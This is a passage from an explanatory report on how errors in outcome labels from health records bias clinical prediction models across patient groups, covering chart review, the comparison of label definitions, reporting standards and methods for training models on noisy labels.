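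Some charts will not contain enough information to judge whether the label is correct. In the heart failure study, reviewers graded their certainty, and the researchers calculated accuracy under stricter and looser definitions of a true case. Counting the undecided charts in each group also helps, because a group that has fewer tests can appear to have more coding errors, as the missing echocardiograms in the Norwegian review showed.

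### How many charts to review

The number of charts needed to estimate a PPV depends on the expected PPV and the acceptable margin of error, d:

n = 1.96² × PPV × (1 − PPV) / d²

Estimating a PPV near 80% with a margin of 5 percentage points requires 246 charts per group. The margin for the difference between two groups is then about 7 points, so a review of this size could easily miss gaps as small as those between women and men in the Norwegian study's heart attack and heart failure codes. Halving the margin requires four times as many charts.

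Missed disease is much harder to measure. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 female patients and 500 of them are labelled "yes". With a PPV of 80%, 400 of these women have the disease. Reviewers then read 300 of the other 9,500 charts and find six missed cases, or 2%. If 2% of all 9,500 women have the disease, the label has missed 190 cases, and its sensitivity is 400 / (400 + 190), or 68%.

That estimate is based on only six patients. The table gives the result for different numbers of missed cases, with a 95% confidence interval calculated as if the PPV were exact.

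| Missed cases in 300 unlabelled charts | Estimated sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 78% to 100% |
| 3 | 81% | 59% to 95% |
| 6 | 68% | 49% to 85% |
| 12 | 51% | 38% to 67% |

If reviewers found six missed cases among women and three among an equal number of men, the label would seem 13 percentage points less sensitive in women, but this gap would depend on three charts and could easily be due to chance.

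With six missed cases, the uncertainty is wide enough that a model trained on the label could give a woman with a true risk of 10% an estimate anywhere from about 6% to 9.5%, even if the errors were unrelated to her other characteristics. A clinic that treats patients with estimates above 7.5% would not know whether she was going untreated because of label errors.

To estimate the sensitivity to within 5 points, reviewers would have to read about 3,600 unlabelled charts, nearly 15 times as many as for the PPV. Plans for real reviews have a similar imbalance. In *Accuracy of using automated methods for detecting adverse events*, researchers studying three hospital complications planned to read 639 charts with a positive result and 3,099 with a negative one.

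### Weighting the charts correctly

Reviewers usually read a much larger share of labelled charts than of unlabelled ones, and a developer who ignores this will overestimate sensitivity. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example with 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled patients. Reviewers read 50 charts from each group and find 49 true cases among the labelled patients and three among the unlabelled ones. Dividing 49 by 52 gives a sensitivity of 94%. But each labelled chart represents two patients and each unlabelled chart represents 20, so the estimated totals are 98 labelled and 60 unlabelled cases. The correct sensitivity estimate is 98 / (98 + 60), or 62%.

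Bhasin and colleagues offer a free calculator that makes this correction. They report a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 68% for the example, which looks much too narrow. Three missed cases in 50 charts are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%, which would put the sensitivity between roughly 37% and 89%. A developer who relied on the published interval could mistake a chance difference between groups for a real one.

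Developers can get more information from the same number of charts by sampling more heavily from patients whose labels are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 unlabelled women have a warning sign, such as a raised BNP or a prescription for a drug that removes excess fluid, and 150 of the 190 missed cases are among them. If reviewers take about 115 of their 300 charts from these women and 185 from the rest, their estimate of the number of missed cases will be about as precise as one from 600 charts chosen at random. In that estimate, each chart from a woman with a warning sign counts for about nine patients, and each of the others counts for about 46.

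The same approach can show which part of a rule fails. In *Validation of Algorithms Used to Identify Red Blood Cell Transfusion Related Admissions*, the label required both a low haemoglobin result and a transfusion soon afterwards. The researchers also sampled hospital stays that met only one condition to look for missing laboratory results and unrecorded transfusions.

A language model could extend the search by reading all 9,500 unlabelled charts and flagging those that mention signs of heart failure. Reviewers would still need to read a random sample of the charts it did not flag, to estimate how many cases it missed and whether it missed more in one group.

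### Comparing published label definitions

Sun and colleagues tested whether the choice of label definition affects groups differently. They recommend six steps:

1. List the patient groups to compare.
2. Decide which kind of accuracy matters most, such as high sensitivity in every group.
3. Write the label definition with that priority in mind.
4. Obtain a reference standard, or an approximate one if chart review is impossible.
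5. Calculate accuracy in each group.
6. Revise the definition to reduce any gaps, and calculate again.

An outcome definition that requires a hospital stay may miss more disease in a group with less access to hospital care. A developer could drop that requirement and check whether the gap between groups shrinks.

They applied the approach to records from a New York hospital, using five published definitions of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and three of type 2 diabetes. Depending on the definition, the number of patients identified ranged from 1,075 to 12,933 for Crohn's disease and from 6,155 to 132,358 for diabetes.

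Definitions of Crohn's disease that required a hospital stay or emergency visit were more sensitive for men and Black patients. Two definitions that also accepted outpatient visits were generally more sensitive for women and White patients. Sun and colleagues suggest that men and Black patients at the hospital they studied more often received their diagnosis or care during an emergency. A developer who required a hospital stay to exclude doubtful cases could therefore change the mix of patients as well as the number of errors.

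Of the three definitions of diabetes, one was about equally sensitive in all the groups. The second was more sensitive for women and Black patients, and the third for men and White patients. Sun and colleagues suggest that these gaps may arise because the second and third definitions exclude insulin from the list of qualifying drugs. That exclusion alone cannot explain the gaps, since they run in opposite directions.

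The study's main weakness is its reference standard. Sun and colleagues had no chart review, so they counted a patient as truly ill if the patient met most of the definitions (at least three of the five for Crohn's disease). Every definition relied on the same hospital's records. A patient whom no doctor had diagnosed would meet none of the definitions and count as healthy, so the study could not detect the kind of missed disease that most worries Chen and colleagues.

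Sun and colleagues' results suggest that all five definitions of Crohn's disease missed a larger share of cases in Black patients than in White patients. Each definition found the disease less often in Black patients, although Sun and colleagues cite research that it is about equally common in both groups and that Black patients are underdiagnosed. If the definitions all missed the same Black patients, the majority vote would count those patients as correctly labelled.

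Under a majority vote, definitions also score better when they resemble one another. Two of the diabetes definitions each identified more than 120,000 patients, so the third, with 6,155, had little influence on who counted as ill, and its measured sensitivity was bound to be low. For Crohn's disease, two definitions listed only codes from the older version of the ICD, and one listed only codes from the newer version. Unless the hospital's data system translated the codes, how many votes a patient received could have depended on the year of treatment. The reported sensitivities and PPVs therefore measure how well each definition agrees with the others, which may differ from how well it identifies the disease.

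The comparison by race was also incomplete, because for most of the definitions, only about half of the identified patients were recorded as Black or White. The study is good evidence that reasonable definitions select different groups of patients, but weak evidence about which definition is fairest.

### Checks beyond the chart

A developer can look for disease missing from the chart by following patients labelled "no" and counting how many are admitted with heart failure in the next year. If 3% of the women and 1.5% of the men of similar age and health are admitted, the label may have missed more of the women's disease. Some of these patients will have become ill only after the label was assigned, so admissions in the first few weeks are stronger evidence of missed disease than admissions many months later.

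However, a hospital admission also has to be diagnosed and coded, so the same group's cases could be missed again. Deaths from any cause are recorded more reliably, but they include many that heart failure didn't cause. Test results don't depend on coding, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that these results exist only for patients who came in for care. They recommend comparing several imperfect measures. The comparison is most convincing when the measures have different weaknesses.

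Independent screening is the most direct check. The hospital could invite a random sample of unlabelled patients from each group for an echocardiogram, much as researchers gave ECG patches to people without a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. Sample size is still a problem, because if 2% of unlabelled patients have undiagnosed heart failure, 300 scans will find only about six cases. The results can also be misleading if the sickest patients in one group are less willing or able to attend than those in another.

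An easier check is to compare how often doctors test patients at equal risk. The developer matches women and men on age, symptoms, medical history and urgency, then compares the share of each group who had a troponin test. Matching is necessary because it can reverse the result, as it did for the difference in troponin testing between Black and White patients in Boston. Even with good matching, a difference in testing rates does not show how many of the untested patients were ill.

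Sometimes the law rules out chart review. French researchers, for example, are not allowed to trace patients in the national claims database back to their medical records. In *Intra-database validation of case-identifying algorithms using reconstituted electronic health records*, experts instead used histories rebuilt from the claims to judge whether patients had the disease. They could catch a badly written labeling rule because they saw each patient's drugs, procedures and hospital stays together. But the histories came from the same data as the labels, so a disease that left no trace in the claims would be missing from both.

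### What reporting standards and regulators ask

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that papers on clinical prediction models should report. Authors should define the outcome, explain why they chose it and how they assessed it, and state whether they assessed it the same way across sociodemographic groups. If the assessment required judgement, they should describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. They should also report any blinding, whether they checked data quality similarly in each group, and how well the model performed in important subgroups.

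TRIPOD+AI is a reporting standard, and Collins and colleagues state that it does not prescribe how to develop a model. If authors don't know something on the checklist, they should say so. They could therefore comply by reporting that nobody had checked the label.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of a model and the risk of bias in its evaluation. Four of its questions are about whether the developers defined and assessed the outcome appropriately, did so in a similar way for all participants, assessed it without knowing the model's inputs, and left a suitable interval between measuring the inputs and the outcome.

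Both standards focus on whether the method is the same for everyone, but the same method can be less accurate for some groups. English researchers applied the same rule to women's and men's GP records, yet the records omitted a larger share of women's heart attacks. It would be more useful for developers to check whether the label's sensitivity and PPV are similar across groups.

Labels from routine care also fit poorly with the requirement that whoever assesses the outcome should not know the model's inputs. A doctor who diagnoses heart failure knows the patient's age, sex and symptoms, which the model may use as inputs. Moons and colleagues leave the overall judgement to the user, so an unfavourable answer does not automatically lead to a poor rating.

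Regulators' demands are more general. According to Ceccon and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but does not specify how. Cross and colleagues report that an action plan by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stresses the need to reduce bias in medical AI. Neither account mentions a minimum label sensitivity or a required chart review. Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators use PROBAST+AI to assess medical software, which would at least make checking the outcome definition a routine part of their review.

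American discrimination law may offer another way to check a label. Obermeyer and colleagues compare flawed labels to the minimum height and weight that a prison system once required of job applicants as a stand-in for strength. The Supreme Court ruled against the requirement in 1977 because it discriminated against women and the prison system had not tested strength directly. This is only an analogy, since the case was about hiring.

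### How often published models comply

Papers nearly always define their outcome but report much less about who assessed it and how. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* applies the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist to seven studies of models for bladder leakage after childbirth. All seven met the checklist's item on defining the outcome, but only one described its assessors, and none reported blinding or discussed known health inequalities. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies of cancer patients, every study defined its outcome, but few reported blinding or how assessors made subjective judgements.

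Reviews of cardiovascular models differ on how often studies report blinding the outcome assessment. *Risk prediction models for cardiac rupture after acute myocardial infarction* found that all the studies defined the outcome but none reported blinding its assessment. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, which covers models for tears in the body's main artery, found that more than 95% of studies met the reporting requirements for both. The difference could reflect the kinds of outcome involved or how strictly the reviewers scored each paper. Both reviews appear to have used the 2015 version of the TRIPOD reporting guideline, which did not require studies to report whether outcomes were assessed consistently across groups.

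Even scores based on TRIPOD+AI are hard to interpret. A single item covers the outcome's definition, its timing, the reasons for choosing it and its consistency across groups, so a reviewer might give credit to a paper that reports only some of these. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, provides a scoring tool that divides the checklist into 136 elements, which should make scores more uniform.

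Checks of the label itself may be rarer than these scores suggest. Only 8% of studies that used French administrative data on infectious diseases evaluated their disease definitions, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*. Evaluations of software that extracts information from medical text, which developers can use to create labels, have similar gaps. In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports, only one study fully reported how it had addressed fairness, and six did not mention fairness.

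## How developers can improve labels and train on imperfect ones

A developer who finds errors in a label can either redefine the label or keep it and change how the model learns from it. Redefining it is usually better when the records contain some evidence of the cases the label missed, because the model can then learn from those patients directly. Without such evidence, the developer can only estimate how many cases were missed and what those patients are like.

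### Combining codes, notes, tests and prescriptions

Researchers at CALIBER, a British platform for health-record research, define labels on a national scale by combining GP records, hospital diagnoses and procedures, prescriptions, measurements such as blood pressure, and death records. *UK phenomics platform for developing and validating electronic health record phenotypes* describes how they applied this approach to a sample of 15 million people, covering 51 diseases and other characteristics, with up to six kinds of accuracy checks.

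How developers combine sources matters as much as which sources they choose. Suppose heart failure codes have 75% sensitivity and 97% specificity, as in the pooled estimates from McCormick and colleagues, and a search of clinical notes has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The table gives the accuracy of each rule if 5% of patients have heart failure and errors in the two sources are independent.

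| Rule for a "yes" label | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 75% | 97% | 57% |
| Note | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Code or note | 95% | 92% | 39% |
| Code and note | 60% | 99.9% | 95% |

In practice the mistakes overlap, because a disease the doctor missed appears in neither the codes nor the notes. In the earlier example, doctors diagnosed heart failure in 60 of the 100 women and 80 of the 100 men who had it, and codes captured 90% of those diagnoses. If 90% also appear in the notes, independently of the codes, accepting either source raises the totals from 54 to 59 women and from 72 to 79 men. The label now captures nearly every diagnosis, but its sensitivity in women is still three-quarters of that in men.

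Each added source also brings its own false positives. In the Dutch study of heart attack and stroke labels, aspirin prescriptions alone supplied nearly a third of the events, and GPs had written some of those prescriptions for pain.

### Requiring objective evidence

A developer can remove many false positives by requiring a test result as well as a code. In the Norwegian chart review, 75% of all heart failure codes were correct, compared with 97% of those in patients who had an echocardiogram. But requiring an echocardiogram would also have removed about a fifth of the true cases that the codes had found, and more if some of the patients whose diagnosis reviewers could not confirm did have heart failure.

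Requiring a test as well as a diagnosis code removes more correct "yes" labels from groups that doctors test less. Suppose that codes capture 80% of heart failure in both sexes, but only 50% of the women with a correct code had an echocardiogram, compared with 70% of the men. If the label requires both the code and an echocardiogram, its sensitivity falls from 80% in both sexes to 40% in women and 56% in men. Some official definitions create the same problem. Chang and Wiens point out that several definitions of sepsis depend on a blood culture, so a patient who never had one is negative by definition.

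As a compromise, developers can accept either an abnormal scan or a cardiologist's diagnosis plus treatment for heart failure. Or they can require the test for a "yes" but treat untested patients as unknown instead of healthy, which calls for one of the training methods described below.

### Choosing a different outcome

If a label measures the wrong thing, as medical costs did in the programme for patients who needed extra help, the developer has to choose another outcome, because better recording will not help. When the aim is to predict costs, Chen and colleagues suggest adding a fairness penalty to training. They cite research on the formulas that set payments to American health insurers. These formulas set payments too low for people with some conditions, including mental illness. A penalty for underpaying for one such group removed nearly all of the underpayment and hardly affected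 overall accuracy. This worked because insurers know what each member's care cost. When diagnoses are missing, developers don't have the correct values they would need to calculate such a penalty.

Developers can also label only a more severe form of the disease, which doctors are less likely to miss. In a study of chronic kidney disease, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated that doctors tested about 58% of people with late-stage disease in any six months, compared with 2.5% of people with early disease or none. A label for late-stage disease would depend much less on testing habits. However, a model trained on it would be less useful for finding patients early, when treatment could do more to slow the disease.

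### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a label's sensitivity (se) and specificity (sp), the label error equation can be solved for the true risk, p, given the risk the model has learned, q:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

In the invented clinic, the label had no false positives and a sensitivity of 60% in women and 90% in men. The correction divides each group's learned risk by the label's sensitivity in that group, which recovers the true risk of 10% for both women (0.06 / 0.6) and men (0.09 / 0.9). The developer needs a separate sensitivity for each group, because using the average of 75% for both would give 8% for women and 12% for men.

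The clinic could make the same decisions by changing the thresholds instead of the estimates. To treat everyone with a true risk above 7.5%, it would treat women with estimates above 4.5% and men with estimates above 6.75%.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, build the correction into training. A model learns by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for each prediction that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Write A for the penalty a prediction would receive if the correct label were "yes", and B for the penalty if it were "no". The corrected loss is:

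for a patient labelled "yes": (sp × A − (1 − se) × B) / (se + sp − 1)

for a patient labelled "no": (se × B − (1 − sp) × A) / (se + sp − 1)

To see why this works, suppose 100 women have the disease and receive the same prediction, and the label has a sensitivity of 60% and no false positives. The 60 women labelled "yes" each contribute (A − 0.4B) / 0.6, for a total of 100A − 40B. The 40 labelled "no" each contribute B, which brings the total to 100A, the same penalty as if all 100 labels had been correct. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the true loss on average for any error rates, as long as the label is better than guessing.

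They tested the method by flipping labels in six small public datasets. One was a heart disease dataset with 270 patients and 13 inputs. After they flipped 30% of its "yes" labels and 10% of its "no" labels, the model trained with the corrected loss classified 84% of test patients correctly, compared with 57% to 81% for four other methods. When they flipped 40% of both kinds of label, the model's accuracy fell to 57%, barely better than calling everyone healthy.

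The main practical difficulty is estimating the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck for such methods, because it requires correct labels, several noisy labels per patient or further assumptions. A chart review of realistic size gives only an imprecise estimate. In the earlier example, the confidence interval for sensitivity was 49% to 85%, so a learned risk of 6.8% could correspond to a true risk of 8% to 14%.

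Even a small mistake about specificity matters for low-risk patients. If the women's label has a specificity of 99% and the developer assumes 100%, a woman with a true risk of 10% gets a corrected estimate of 11.5%, but a woman with a true risk of 1% gets 2.7%. Natarajan and colleagues found that their method tolerated wrong error rates fairly well, but they measured the share of patients classified correctly, which can stay high even when risk estimates are poor.

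The method also assumes that label errors depend only on whether a patient has the disease, or on disease and group if the developer uses separate rates for each group. It cannot correct errors that also depend on other features, such as chest pain. In the earlier example, the model learned a risk of 6% for a woman without chest pain and 8% for a woman with chest pain, even though the second woman's true risk was lower. Dividing both by an average sensitivity of 60% gives 10% and 13%, so the woman with the lower true risk still gets the higher estimate.

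### Learning from reliable positives

Often only the "yes" labels are trustworthy. Halpern, Horng and colleagues (2016) offer a method for this situation in *Electronic medical record phenotyping using the anchor and learn framework*. An expert chooses an "anchor", a record entry that almost nobody without the disease has, though many people with the disease lack it. For heart failure, the anchor might be a visit to a specialist heart failure clinic.

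The developer removes the anchor from the inputs and trains a model to predict, from the rest of the record, which patients have it. The developer then divides the model's estimate by the share of people with the disease who have the anchor. If 30% of patients with heart failure visit the clinic, a patient with a 6% chance of a visit has a 20% chance of heart failure. This is the same correction as before, with the anchor as a label that has very low sensitivity and no false positives. With an anchor, though, the developer can estimate the 30% without reviewing charts, by averaging the model's predictions among patients who have it. This average is accurate if the rest of those patients' records make the disease almost certain. Otherwise, it will be too low and the corrected risks too high.

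The method also assumes that, among people with the disease, having the anchor is unrelated to anything else in the record. Unequal referral would break this assumption. Suppose that 20% of women with heart failure and 40% of men with it visit the clinic, and the developer divides by 30% for everyone. If the inputs reveal sex, a woman with a true risk of 15% gets an estimate of 10%, while a man with the same risk gets 20%.

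MIT CSAIL's summary of the anchor and learn framework reports that, without manual labels, the method performed about as well as supervised learning in an emergency department. Halpern and Sontag's earlier paper, *Using Anchors to Estimate Clinical State without Labeled Data*, tested the models against emergency doctors' answers about nine characteristics of their patients. These tests used real records with real gaps, but doctors' answers are a poor standard for judging whether a model finds disease that the doctors overlooked.

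### Learning the error pattern from reviewed charts

Tjandra and Wiens designed a method for label errors that depend on patients' characteristics. It needs a small set of patients whose labels reviewers have checked, including some whose labels were wrong. The method trains two neural networks together. The main network predicts the disease from the patient's data. The helper network uses the same data and the recorded label to estimate the chance that the label is correct.

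Both networks first train on the reviewed patients. Training then continues on the whole dataset, updating the two networks in turn. While the helper is fixed, the main network learns from every patient's recorded label but gives less weight to labels that the helper rates as unreliable. While the main network is fixed, the helper learns to rate labels as unreliable when they disagree with the main network's predictions. The reviewed patients remain in training throughout because, without them, the helper could satisfy its objective by rating every label as unreliable. After training, doctors need only the main network.

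Giving doubtful labels less weight would also reduce the influence of any group with many errors. If the helper estimates that 40% of women's labels and 20% of men's are wrong, the average weight is 0.6 for women and 0.8 for men. Tjandra and Wiens divide each group's weights by the group's average so that women and men count equally again.

They tested the method on simulated data, data about income and reoffending, and intensive care records from Boston, which they used to predict acute respiratory failure and shock. Their score combined AUROC with a measure of how similar the model's error rates were across groups. For respiratory failure, the method scored 0.84 and the next best method scored 0.81. The reviewed set was only 2% of the training data, or about 250 intensive care stays.

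However, the added errors differed greatly from missed diagnoses. In one set of experiments, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the majority group and 40% in the minority group. Fewer than 5% of the patients had respiratory failure, so at least three-quarters of the wrong labels must have marked patients without respiratory failure as having it.

The difference matters because reweighting does little to correct for missed cases. In the invented clinic, 60 of 1,000 women have a correct "yes" label, 40 have a wrong "no" and 900 have a correct "no", so the true risk is 10%. Even if the helper identified all 40 wrong labels and gave them no weight, the model would learn a risk of 60 / 960, or 6.25%, up from 6% without reweighting. Dividing by the group's average weight changes how much women count in training, but not the proportion of cases among them. The rest of the correction would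 have to come from the reviewed patients. Consistent with this, Tjandra and Wiens found that much of their method's benefit came from keeping those patients in the later stages of training.

The reviewed set also has to represent the patients the model is intended for. In most of the tests, performance held up when the minority group made up 20% to 80% of the reviewed set, but it could fall when one group dominated more heavily. It also fell noticeably when the reviewed set was 3% of the training data or less. If chart reviewers cannot recognise heart failure in women who never had a scan, the helper will learn to treat those women's "no" labels as correct, a limitation that these experiments could not test.

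### Why discarding suspect labels can backfire

Many other methods discard patients whose labels are probably wrong. Tjandra and Wiens warn that this could remove more women from a model of cardiovascular disease, because more of their labels are wrong. The calculation above shows that discarding the 40 undiagnosed women also removes 40 true cases from the training data, and the women who remain still appear to have a risk of about 6%.

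Real filters can do worse, because they have to estimate which labels are wrong. A common rule is to treat a label as suspect if the model gives it a low probability. If doctors have missed most heart attacks in women without chest pain, the model learns to predict that such women are healthy. It then gives a low probability to the few heart attacks that doctors did record in these women, so the filter discards the correct labels that are most needed for training.

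Developers who correct a suspect label can keep the patient in the data. Adebayo and colleagues estimate how much changing each training label would alter a model's calibration in a chosen group, rank the labels by this effect, and examine the most influential first. Their ranking was 10% to 40% better than alternatives at identifying training examples that improved performance in a group. They used non-medical data with artificial errors, and the method needs accurate test labels to measure calibration. Hospital reviewers could start with the charts of the highest-ranked patients.

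### Modelling who gets tested

When the errors come from undertesting, a developer can model doctors' decisions to test. The simplest approach is to train only on tested patients. Chang and Wiens note that this gives correct risks if the inputs include everything that affects both the decision to test and the disease. The Boston catheterization study shows that this approach can fail badly when doctors use information that the model lacks.

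Chang and Wiens developed a method that also uses untested patients. It assumes that tests are accurate and that a patient's group affects her chance of being tested, but not her risk of disease once the model knows her other inputs. The method works as follows:

1. Train a disease model on tested patients.
2. Train a second model to estimate every patient's chance of being tested, using the inputs and the patient's group.
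3. Give each untested patient a temporary label equal to the disease model's current estimate, such as 0.1.
4. Retrain the disease model on real and temporary labels, with an extra penalty explained below.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The penalty compares each patient's recorded label with the chance of recording a "yes", which is the estimated risk multiplied by the chance of a test. A "no" is stronger evidence that a patient is healthy if doctors would normally have tested that patient. For an untested patient with a temporary label of 10%, one round of retraining would pull the estimate towards about 9.2% if the chance of a test was 90%, and 9.9% if it was 10%. Estimates therefore fall less in groups that doctors rarely test.

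In simulations where doctors tested a quarter of patients, and tested one group twice as often as the other, the method had a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for labelling untested patients as not having the disease. Training only on tested patients had a higher median, 0.815, but when the researchers varied the relationship between inputs and disease, its worst result was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for their method. The method also had the smallest median difference between groups.

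They then used records of 5,301 intensive care patients to predict sepsis. About 90% had had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the labels as correct and hid some of them by simulating doctors who tested fewer patients. Their method's median AUROC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the correct labels. Several methods, including theirs, produced a smaller performance gap between Black and White patients than training on all the correct labels did, so accurate labels do not guarantee equal performance.

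The assumption about groups is doubtful for heart disease, where men can have a higher risk than women with the same measurements. If the model does not include sex as an input, it may attribute part of that real difference to a difference in testing. The method also provides no information about patients whom doctors never test. If doctors never order a troponin test for women whose only symptom is nausea, these women's records contain no evidence of how many are having heart attacks.

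Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used the timing of diagnosis to estimate what testing has missed. If one group's kidney disease is usually advanced by the time doctors find it, they have probably been testing that group too little. They used a hidden Markov model, which describes how a patient moves through stages that nobody observes directly. The stages were no disease, early disease and late disease, and patients could not return to an earlier one. In each six-month period, a patient had some chance of moving to the next stage and some chance of having a test that would reveal their current stage.

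The researchers fitted the model to 123,460 participants in the UK Biobank study. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test, and women's odds were 0.69 times men's. The researchers then estimated how likely each undiagnosed person was to have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as the best-monitored patients. They kept every existing diagnosis, used these probabilities to randomly assign new labels to everyone else, and trained an ordinary prediction model on the result. In people without diabetes, the ratio of observed to expected cases fell from 1.55 to 1.01, where 1 is ideal.

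That improvement is limited evidence of better labels, because the "observed" cases included those that the hidden Markov model had added. The ratio shows that the new prediction model reproduced its labels, not that the added patients had kidney disease. Simulations with known disease provide better evidence. In these, the ratio in the undertested group improved from 1.34 to 1.02 when every assumption held, but only to 1.20 when the simulated tests missed 5% to 10% of cases. When disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the model overestimated that group's risk, with a ratio of 0.90.

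A similar approach might suit heart failure but not a sudden heart attack. Intermittent atrial fibrillation would violate the assumption that patients never return to an earlier stage.

### Using race or sex to offset unequal data

Several of these methods require data on each patient's group during training. Using race or sex as an input to the finished model is more controversial.

Supporters of including them argue that the same record can indicate different risks in different groups. Suppose that 30% of Black patients and 30% of White patients have a family history that raises their risk of heart disease from 4% to 16%. Doctors record it for 90% of the White patients who have it, but for only 50% of the Black patients who do. Among patients with no recorded family history, the true risk is then 6.1% for Black patients and 4.5% for White patients. If the two groups are the same size, a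 model without race estimates about 5.4% for both. Adding race corrects the estimates and would put these Black patients above a treatment threshold of 6%. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite research suggesting that such inputs can benefit some groups.

Chen and colleagues warn that adding race or sex to a model without understanding how it relates to the outcome can make inequalities worse. Their example is a score that predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally. The score gives Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of success because earlier studies found lower success rates among them, but the cause of that association is poorly understood. Records of race can also be wrong or missing.

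Which side is right can depend on the quality of the outcome labels. If the labels in the family history example missed half of Black patients' heart disease, a model that includes race would estimate their risk at 3.1%, below the White patients' 4.5%. Including race corrected for poorly recorded family history, but here it would also reproduce the missed diagnoses. Developers therefore still need to check the labels when they include race or sex in a model.

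Leaving out sex, ethnicity and deprivation is not a substitute for correction either. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues dropped these three inputs from the uncorrected kidney model, the ratio in people without diabetes stayed at 1.55. Most of the difference in testing came from diabetes, which was still an input.

Chang and Wiens compromise by giving a patient's group to the model of testing but not to the model of disease. This lets a developer correct for unequal testing without basing anyone's prediction directly on race. However, predictions will be less accurate if risk really differs between groups in ways that the other inputs do not capture. This loss of accuracy is easier to justify for race, which is often a proxy for living conditions that a developer could measure, than for sex, which the PREVENT equations use to predict heart disease separately in women and men.

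### What correction cannot do for individuals

A correction can restore the right number of cases without identifying the missed patients. In the invented clinic, 940 of 1,000 women are labelled "no", and 40 of those 940 are ill. The corrected model predicts the right total of 100 cases, but developers still cannot tell from the labels which 40 women doctors missed.

In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this a "lottery of mistakes". They count a prediction as "regretful" if checking it against the noisy label gives the wrong answer about whether it was correct. For example, if a woman with heart failure is labeled healthy and the model predicts that she is healthy, the prediction looks correct. They prove that the expected share of regretful predictions equals the share of wrong labels, so a better training method cannot reduce that share.

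Researchers flipped 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels in five clinical datasets, covering shock, lung cancer and death, then compared ordinary training with the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues. In one mortality dataset with 40% of positive labels flipped, the correction reduced the model's error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%, but the share of regretful predictions was 19.5% with both methods.

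The share of wrong labels would be much lower for most heart conditions. About half the patients in the mortality data had the outcome, so flipping 40% of their labels made about 20% of all labels wrong. If 5% of patients had heart failure and the label missed 40% of them, only 2% of all labels would be wrong. The correction also reduced the most dangerous kind of regret, in which a wrong prediction appears to be right. In the mortality data, these cases fell from 17.3% to 5.8% of predictions.

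Nagaraj and colleagues identify the least trustworthy predictions by using known error rates to generate many plausible versions of the correct labels, then training a model on each. A patient's case is ambiguous if the models' predictions often conflict with her plausible labels. A hospital could send such patients to a doctor instead of relying on the model. In one dataset on shock, with 20% of positive labels flipped to negative, withholding the most ambiguous 40% of predictions reduced errors among the rest by 6.6% compared with using the usual measure of confidence to choose which predictions to withhold.

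This approach still depends on knowing the error rates, and it could affect groups unequally. If women's labels contain more errors, the hospital will withhold more predictions for women. That could help them if a doctor then examines them carefully, but not if the doctors examining them are the same ones who overlooked women's heart disease.

### Which methods have been tested on heart disease

The table lists the data on which researchers tested each method and where the label errors came from.

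| Method | Test data | Source of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss (Natarajan and colleagues) | Six small datasets, including one on heart disease | Added at random |
| Anchors (Halpern and colleagues) | Emergency department records | Real gaps in records |
| Two networks (Tjandra and Wiens) | Respiratory failure, shock, income, reoffending, simulated data | Added according to patients' characteristics |
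| Model of testing (Chang and Wiens) | Sepsis, simulated patients | Simulated decisions to test |
| Hidden Markov model (Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues) | Kidney disease, simulated patients | Real and simulated undertesting |
| Plausible labels (Nagaraj and colleagues) | Shock, lung cancer, mortality | Added at random to positive labels |

None of these tests started with real errors in cardiovascular diagnoses and compared the corrected model with an independent examination of the same patients. Natarajan and colleagues used real heart disease data, but the errors were artificial.

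Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, reviewed 60 papers on medical label noise, including two studies of heart abnormalities on ECGs and one that detected atrial fibrillation with a light-based pulse sensor. All three trained models on noisy labels and tested them on verified ones. However, their label errors came from inexperienced or disagreeing readers, or from labeling software. A misread ECG is easier to correct than a diagnosis missed because the patient never had an ECG.

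A developer using any of these methods for heart disease should therefore keep some reviewed charts out of training, including charts of patients labelled "no", and use them to compare the corrected and uncorrected models in each patient group.
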